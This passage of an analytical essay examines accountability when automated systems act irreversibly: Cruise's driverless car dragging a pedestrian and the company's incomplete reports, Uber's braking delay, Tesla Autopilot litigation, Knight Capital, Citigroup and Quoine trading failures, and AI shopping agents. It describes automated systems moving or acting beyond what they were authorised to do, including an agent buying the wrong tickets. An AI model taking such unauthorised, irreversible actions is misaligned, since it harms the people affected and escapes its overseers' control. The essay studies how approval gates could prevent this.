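Cruise has a better defence for the collision than for the pullover. Another driver had knocked the woman into the path of the moving Cruise car, which had less than a second to react. The car then stopped, but began the pullover a twentieth of a second later, though nothing forced it to move. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

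Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath it. That check might have failed here if it had relied on the collision software, which had wrongly placed the woman at the side of the car. It would have needed other evidence, such as footage from a camera on the left of the car, which showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have needed their approval to move. Waiting a few seconds would probably have prevented the dragging.

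The software never established that the woman was under the car. It ended the manoeuvre because one wheel had turned at a different rate from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault. If it had not responded to that difference, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Driverless cars that have to wait for remote approval can get stuck, as they did at junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. But a rule that made them wait only when they might have hit a person would rarely delay anyone.

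A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 35 million miles a year and have one such collision every three or four months at the higher rate, or every three years at the lower. Cruise updated the collision-detection software and said that the new version would have kept the car still. A better detector makes the same mistake less likely, but requiring a remote assistant's approval would also limit the harm from mistakes nobody has anticipated.

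### What did Cruise tell officials?

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff met several groups of officials that day, planning to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

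The city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. Cruise's approach therefore worked only for officials who already knew enough to ask the right question.

Cruise and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video. A Cruise employee remembered offering it to a CPUC analyst by phone, but the analyst did not remember any offer. A CPUC staff member who requested the video in writing two days later also declared that Cruise had never volunteered it.

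The written reports are easier to judge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of the reports it filed one day and ten days after the crash, and first described it in a report on 3 November. Quinn Emanuel attributed the first omission to a paralegal who had little oversight. Koopman notes that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had approved a draft that omitted the dragging. However, NHTSA had the full video from the first day, which makes it harder to argue that Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the agency altogether.

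Journalists saw only a video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers this the clearest wrong and argues that Cruise's misleading of the public became intentional at some point. He also objects to summaries that describe the event as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because they leave out the human driver who hit her and fled.

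| Authority | Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspension of its driverless permits | The car's behaviour and the failure to disclose the dragging |
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement | A false report |

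The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay more. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the regulator turned down calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the woman $8 million in a settlement.

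Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. That November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its agreement with them.

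The fines come to about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise reported or failed to report, not for dragging the woman. The DMV did, however, give the car's behaviour as one reason for the suspension. Cruise said its chief executive, two other senior managers and nine more employees had left. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

The Quinn Emanuel report identifies who approved the wording of a crash report, but not who decided that a car could drive on after a side collision with what might be a person. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent reviewed Cruise's wider safety processes, and the published version of Exponent's analysis blacks out much of its explanation of when a car could pull over.

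### Uber's one-second delay

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

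According to the NTSB, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was approaching Herzberg at 45 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier path. As a result, it failed to recognize that she was walking into the car's lane.

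With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an imminent collision. It didn't brake, because Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay called "action suppression" to stop false alarms from causing violent braking. After that second, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision. The safety driver took the wheel just before impact and braked just after it.

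The delay mattered even if the car could no longer avoid hitting Herzberg. Suppose a car is 22 m from a pedestrian, travelling at 43 mph, and can brake at 7 m/s². If its brakes work at once, it hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph. If they take 0.3 seconds to work, it hits at about 27 mph. Uber's car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, with more than twice the kinetic energy it would have had at 27 mph.

Action suppression in Uber's car was a kind of gate that held back braking and kept the car moving, although a car travelling at 43 mph can reach a safe state only by braking. Cruise's car had no gate to keep it stationary.

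Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system Volvo had built into the car, because that system's radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors. This left the safety driver as the only backup, and she was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Even so, ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) describes the report as assigning most of the blame to Uber.

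In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had neglected a clear duty, which made her conduct easier to prosecute than a design that many people had worked on. But Uber's engineers had months to consider the one-second delay and what would happen if a bored driver looked away.

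### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide fault, which a criminal charge against one person cannot do. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot assists a driver but doesn't replace one, so McGee was still responsible for watching the road.

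In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the website Electrek. The jury valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla said it could not find some of the data the car had recorded around the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the collision. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

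Tesla's appeal was still open in November 2026. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that the Tesla's driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both arguments could be partly right, as the jury's division of fault implies.

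Florida's attorney general, backed by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. If it used the full $129 million in compensation, the total would stay the same. Business groups say the verdict could discourage new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

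### Naming someone before the crash

Several newer laws specify in advance who is accountable for automated driving, so that courts don't have to work it out after a crash without a rule to follow.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates three roles. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. If a car can drive itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". That person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but can be if they ignore a request to take over and the time allowed runs out. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies to withhold important safety information from the authorities, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is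 seriously injured. This offence is aimed at conduct like Cruise's incomplete reports.

German law requires vehicles that operate without a driver on board to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper and manufacturer have separate duties, so the supervisor does not answer for everything.

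When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Under a state law known as AB 1777, officers can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the DMV can use it as evidence when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

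Many countries apply United Nations technical requirements when they approve new vehicles. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and in some versions change lanes, without the driver's attention. The manufacturer has to prove that the system meets the requirements, but national law determines who is liable.

| Rules | Who must answer | Status at the end of 2026 |
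|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised entity, and a licensed operator if nobody is in charge | Passed in 2024; the government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 |
| German autonomous driving law | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | In force since July 2021 |
| California's AB 1777 | Manufacturer | Notices possible since 1 July 2026 |
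| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturer, when seeking approval | In force since January 2021 |

A UN working group has also drafted a wider regulation for automated driving. Its parent body was due to vote on the draft in June 2026, and on the usual timetable the regulation could not take effect before early 2027.

Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. A separate event data recorder also stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. Together they can show whether a person or the system was driving and how the car moved.

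They would have answered few of the questions about Cruise. Everyone knew that no human was driving, and the video showed the movement. Exponent had to go through detailed sensor data, using Cruise's own software and help from its engineers, to discover that the car's software had recorded a side impact. A recorder would be more useful to an outside investigator if it also stored the reason for each emergency manoeuvre and what the software registered as being in the car's path.

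### Does permission for the system cover every manoeuvre?

The DMV allowed Cruise to operate without a safety driver, and the CPUC allowed it to charge for rides. If that permission covered everything the car did, it covered pulling over with a woman underneath the car, much as the Sammis–Star relay was authorized to open a healthy line.

There are good reasons to authorise a driving system as a whole. Nobody could approve each steering and braking command in time, and trying to would make the car slower to stop. Human drivers don't need approval for every turn either; an examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the state then lets that person drive for decades. A regulator can also find patterns across millions of miles of driving that no review of a single manoeuvre would reveal, such as consistently braking slightly late.

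General permission does not excuse every act either. A driverless car must obey traffic law, just as a licensed driver must. Cruise's car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, which Koopman thinks may have broken a California rule on pedestrians in crosswalks. On this view, a manoeuvre that breaks the law goes beyond the permission, and the company that holds the permit must answer for it.

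But general permission looks weakest in cases like the pullover, which no traffic rule clearly prohibited. Regulators approve a driving system based on evidence about the situations in which the company has tested it. Cruise needed three weeks after the crash to review how often its software might make the same mistake, so regulators could not have relied on that information when they granted the permits. It is hard to see how permission based on ordinary driving could extend to moving a car that has just run someone over.

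German law uses both kinds of permission. An approved vehicle normally drives without anyone's consent, but if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop and propose a manoeuvre for the technical supervisor to approve. Even this rule might not have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, which a vehicle is supposed to do by itself under German law.

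It is probably best to give driverless cars general permission to drive, with a short list of exceptions. For ordinary driving, authorising the whole system is the only workable method, and it gives the public one company to hold to account. After a possible collision with a person, the car should lose its permission to move until someone with separate evidence restores it. A remote assistant who released the car would have to explain why, and the company would have to explain any movement without a release. The regulator would have to defend the list of exceptions, including any danger it had left off.

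## What happens when an automated trade or payment cannot be taken back?

A payment is usually permanent only because a law or a contract makes it so, unlike the injuries of the woman the Cruise car dragged, which nobody could undo. Lawmakers, exchanges and programmers therefore decide which financial transactions are irreversible and who may make exceptions.

### Why are payments final?

Suppose Bank A pays Bank B €50 million at 10 a.m., Bank B uses the money to pay Bank C at 11, and Bank A goes bankrupt at noon. If Bank A's creditors could reclaim the €50 million, Bank B might be unable to pay its own debts, and Bank C would have to worry about money it had received from a healthy bank. Some European countries used to have a "zero-hour rule" that allowed such claims by treating a bankruptcy as if it had begun at the previous midnight.

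The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 removed that danger for the payment and securities systems it covers. Once an order has entered the system, a later bankruptcy doesn't cancel it. Each system's rules also set a moment after which no one can revoke an order.

Finality protects people who rely on a payment but harms people who make mistakes. Exchanges make an exception by cancelling clearly erroneous trades. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices just before. Exchanges did not cancel the trade of an investor who sold at 55% below. They had chosen the 60% threshold after the event, which drew complaints, and regulators then approved thresholds that traders could know in advance.

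The law can also require a recipient to return the money even when the payment itself is final. In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, accidentally sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money. Some of them kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. Citibank took two years to establish its claim, which would have been worth little if the recipients had vanished.

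Another approach is to shift the loss to someone else. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This compensates the victim without reversing the transfer, and the fraudster may still have the money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight used an automated router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

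1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. To switch it on, the company reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. In the last days of July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked.
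5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when to stop.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of other shares.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8.01 a.m. an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

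Customers had authorised only the shares they ordered, so most of the trades had no customer's permission. But the exchanges saw only orders from a member with valid access, and other traders accepted them in good faith. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors who paid too much had no remedy.

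### A gate before the market

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. Brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it is sent if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker can't run them itself. A narrow exception lets a broker share some of them with another broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

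In LERA's terms, the rule requires an execution gate. The gate checks whether an order is within preset limits, not whether buying the share is wise. A firm that could lose its licence must control the gate, regardless of who wrote the trading program.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so the router kept sending orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also checked orders before they reached the router, but the mistake happened inside it. Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have meant checking orders at the last point before the market,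 and the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check there.

The certificate was also inadequate. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, and that he and the eight senior employees who had reported to him all believed Knight was compliant. Signing a certificate makes someone answerable, but it doesn't uncover faults that nobody has looked for. Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and never considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

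Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had lost in the market, so it probably did little to deter Knight. Such a penalty matters more for firms whose mistakes would mainly hurt others. Knight was liable for operating without the risk controls the rule required, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone meant to break the rule or that each trade was a bad one.

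Since January 2018, European Union rules have required any firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, at every exchange where it has placed them. This "kill function" can't reverse a completed trade, so its value depends on how soon somebody uses it. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. But Knight's staff didn't know which system was at fault, and the firm had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning one. In a case like this, someone needs the authority to use the kill function before the cause is known.

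The EU rules also require firms to check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them. A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and only for that trade, after the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it. At Citigroup in London, a trader acting alone could dismiss hundreds of warnings.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

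On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the order's size, in a field that should have shown the basket's value. The price feed for that field was down, and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. A system with fail-safe defaults would have rejected the order when the price was missing.

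Citigroup's software had two kinds of limit. A trader could not override a hard block, but could dismiss a soft one.

| Limit | Hard block | Soft block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one stock order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Shares in one order | 200 million | None listed |
| One order's share of normal daily trading | None for orders sent this way | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |

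The basket set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of British banks, 65 were hard blocks and the trader could dismiss the other 646. The trader did so with one click, without scrolling down. The soft limit on the whole basket triggered a warning, but the warning gave no value because market data was missing. A last window then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

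Here is what happened to the orders, on the FCA's figures:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the value, but they checked each stock separately. With 349 stocks and a limit of $2 billion each, a trader could have sent a basket worth up to $698 billion without exceeding the value limit on any one order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which was $4 billion in May 2022. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. A $4 billion limit would still have allowed a basket 69 times the size the trader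 intended, so it protects against disasters more than ordinary typing errors.

The trading algorithm did more to contain the mistake because it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day, so most of the basket was still unsold and could be cancelled. The trader noticed a growing negative position at 9.07 a.m. and cancelled the remaining sales at 9.10, about 14 minutes after the first sale. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, 24 times what the trader had wanted to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

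Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. A refinery that bypassed an automatic safety shutdown in this way would normally need a permit with an end date.

The team that monitored such orders was on leave. The team covering for it was busy answering clients who were asking why the market had dropped, and it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a separate monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The staff who used that system sent their first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

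The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time. The exchange rejected the purchase for exceeding its €20 million limit per order, so staff split it in two and resubmitted one part. They hadn't noticed that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting an order is normal practice, but the staff treated the rejection as a formatting problem when it could have prompted them to find out what the order was for.

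The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines were for the firm's controls and reflected a 30% discount for settling. Holding the firm responsible seems fairer than mainly blaming the trader, since a typing error is foreseeable and the firm chose what would happen after one.

The sales stood, at least in Stockholm. ForexLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022) reports that the exchange operator Nasdaq said it had found no fault in its systems and no reason to cancel trades. Citigroup said it had "identified the error and corrected it" within minutes. It had cancelled the part of the order that had not yet sold, but investors who sold during the dip because of its orders still bore their losses.

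### Quoine v B2C2: undoing an act also needs authority

A cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore reversed some trades after a failure in April 2017, and the courts held that it had no right to do so (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main trader. Its program placed most of the standing offers that customers traded against.

Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it could no longer read outside prices and stopped making offers. Over the next six days the remaining offers ran out. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available.

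By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that used a fixed price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold at about 250 times the market price. In 13 trades it received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Nobody at Quoine or B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, and neither did the two customers.

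Quoine's chief technical officer found out about the trades the next day. One of the customers pressed him hard to cancel them. He reversed them all without B2C2's consent, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that once the platform had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound its customers but not Quoine. The court disagreed because the clause made no such distinction. Quoine also cited a risk warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine could not add a term to the contract by uploading a page without telling anyone. Even if the warning had been part of the contract, it covered cases where the system changed the price a user had chosen, and here the orders went through as programmed. Quoine's reading would have let it cancel any trade it considered unreasonable.

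Quoine's strongest defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew. When two programs make the contract, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on an exchange floor just before the deal. The judges called this artificial because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a final check by a person.

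The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. Anything he learned between then and the trade would also count, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it is not protected. The judges accepted that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the platform would work, not about a term of the trades.

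Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a summary from a London barristers' chambers, reports that the court split four to one. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought that any reasonable trader who saw a price 250 times too high would know at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should allow a correction.

Mance's view fits most people's sense of fairness better. The majority's test awkwardly favours a programmer who never thinks about who might accept an absurd price over one who does, although a court can sometimes also consider what a reasonable programmer would have known. But the majority's result makes sense given who reversed the trades. An exchange that cancels clearly erroneous trades follows published thresholds and has no stake in the outcome. Quoine, by contrast, had caused the failure and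 lent the ether, and it decided alone, within a day, to reverse the trades. It could also have faced part of the loss, because the two accounts didn't hold enough bitcoin to pay B2C2.

Quoine could have argued that reversing the trades was a good decision because it restored prices close to the market's, but it lacked the authority to reverse them. The reversal was also hard to undo. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the trial that the judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins, because this would cause it too much hardship. B2C2 could claim damages instead.

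The test depends on B2C2's program being deterministic. The same input always produces the same output, so a court can trace the program's behaviour to what Boonen wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case of an AI system that contracts without human involvement and may respond differently to the same input. If such a system generates a price of 10 bitcoin, its programmer may never have considered any price. A court could still ask what the people running the system knew and when they could have stopped it.

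### When nobody has the job of reversing

Some ledgers have no operator who can reverse an entry. In 2016 investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain together. The program paid out money before it reduced the recipient's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this by requesting the same money repeatedly, and took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

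Another part of the program kept the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. During that time Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim their money. On 20 July most of the people running the network switched to this version. Others refused on principle and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

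The DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words, so the attacker could claim to have done only what the contract allowed. Quoine's irreversibility clause helped B2C2 in much the same way. No court decided whether the attacker was right. Supporters of the reversal relied on an informal vote in which holders of only a small fraction of all ether took part. I think "irreversible" misdescribes Ethereum in 2016. Enough people acting together could reverse an entry, but there was no forum in Bovens's sense, because nobody had a duty to hear the attacker, the investors or the objectors first, or to explain the result to them afterwards.

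The forced closures of 10 October 2025 raise the opposite problem, because an exchange applied its rule to close the profitable positions of traders who had done nothing wrong. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cryptocurrency crash to 20:50 UTC and links the crash to sudden news about tariffs.

Many traders had bought perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let them bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. If the price falls by 9%, the exchange closes the position while $100 of the deposit remains. But if the price falls by 12% before the exchange can find a buyer, the trader has lost $1,200, and someone else has to cover the remaining $200. Exchanges keep insurance funds for this. When a fund runs out, they use "autodeleveraging", which closes the positions of traders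 on the winning side.

In autodeleveraging, an exchange closes some traders' positions without their consent, much as a grid operator cuts power to some customers to keep the grid running. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, found that the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes one night. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a similar figure for the same night, $2.047 billion, for the set of coins it studied. Most large exchanges choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, the ratio of the bet to the deposit. This formula can hurt careful traders. If someone bets on one coin rising and another falling so that gains on one offset losses on the other, the exchange may close the winning bet and leave the losing one open.

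Chitra, who works for a firm that models financial risk, describes these closures as "irreversible and atomic". "Atomic" means that they happen all at once or not at all. In traditional finance the nearest equivalent is a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers. When a clearing house has to share out losses, only its members bear them, people usually make the decisions, and disputes go to court.

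Hyperliquid had published its rule, so traders had some warning that it could close their positions. But Chitra estimates that the exchange took between $45 million and $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. That estimate depends on a benchmark calculated after the event, without time pressure. If the estimate is roughly right, Hyperliquid was entitled to close positions but closed too many. An exchange that publishes its rule should still check that its formula takes no more than necessary.

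Chitra also proves that, within the model, no method of sharing losses can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders all at once. The exchange therefore has to choose who will lose out, and it can do so long before a crash. It should have to defend that choice, as a grid operator defends its list of districts to disconnect. Some traders threatened to sue after earlier episodes. By late November 2025, Hyperliquid's customers held almost 50% less in open positions than before the crash, and commentators blamed its closure policy. Customers may punish an exchange sooner than a court would by taking their business elsewhere, but this doesn't restore the positions it closed.

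### When an AI agent pays

When an AI agent shops for a customer, these questions arise many times a day on a small scale. Card schemes normally treat a purchase as authorised if the customer proved their identity and approved the amount, for example with a fingerprint on a phone. An agent may buy something while the customer is asleep and can't approve it, so the industry has been working out what else can count as the customer's permission.

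Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If not, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes that give an agent its own substitute card number, which the customer can limit and cancel without replacing the card.

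A signature on a cart mandate is strong evidence because it covers the particular purchase. An intent mandate is weaker because the customer may be signing the agent's plain-language restatement of the request. Suppose a customer asks for two theatre seats on Saturday for up to €180, and the agent buys two for Sunday at €170. If the signed text reads "Saturday", the record shows that the agent went beyond its instructions. If it reads "this weekend", the record supports the theatre, and the customer has to explain why the purchase was wrong.

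Neither kind of mandate decides who pays for the mistake. That still depends mainly on card rules and on laws written for people:

- In the EU, a bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer did. A broad mandate makes the bank's case much easier.
- A European customer can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if they approved a card payment without an exact amount and the shop charged more than they could reasonably have expected. This would help with a price of €900, but not with the wrong day.
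- In the United States, someone who lends a debit card to a friend is liable if the friend spends too much, until they tell the bank to stop. Whether a court would treat an agent like the friend is unclear.
- Online shoppers in the EU can usually return goods within 14 days for any reason, but not tickets for an event on a particular date.

In the theatre example, the customer would probably bear the loss unless the company that supplied the agent agreed to pay. Card disputes work well for stolen cards and parcels that never arrive, but poorly when the theatre delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

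Coinbase's x402 protocol lets software agents pay for data or services without a card, using stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Payment is usually final within seconds, and the buyer cannot dispute it through a card network. This suits a purchase that costs a fraction of a cent, where a dispute would cost far more than the loss, but it is poorly suited to a large purchase such as a holiday.

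Customers mostly limit how much an agent can spend, but a spending limit doesn't distinguish purchases that can be reversed from those that can't. It is safer to let an agent buy a €300 coat that can be returned than a €90 train ticket that can't be refunded. A better default would let the agent buy returnable goods within its budget and require the customer to sign the exact cart for anything the seller won't take back.

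## When can an automated decision about a person not be undone?

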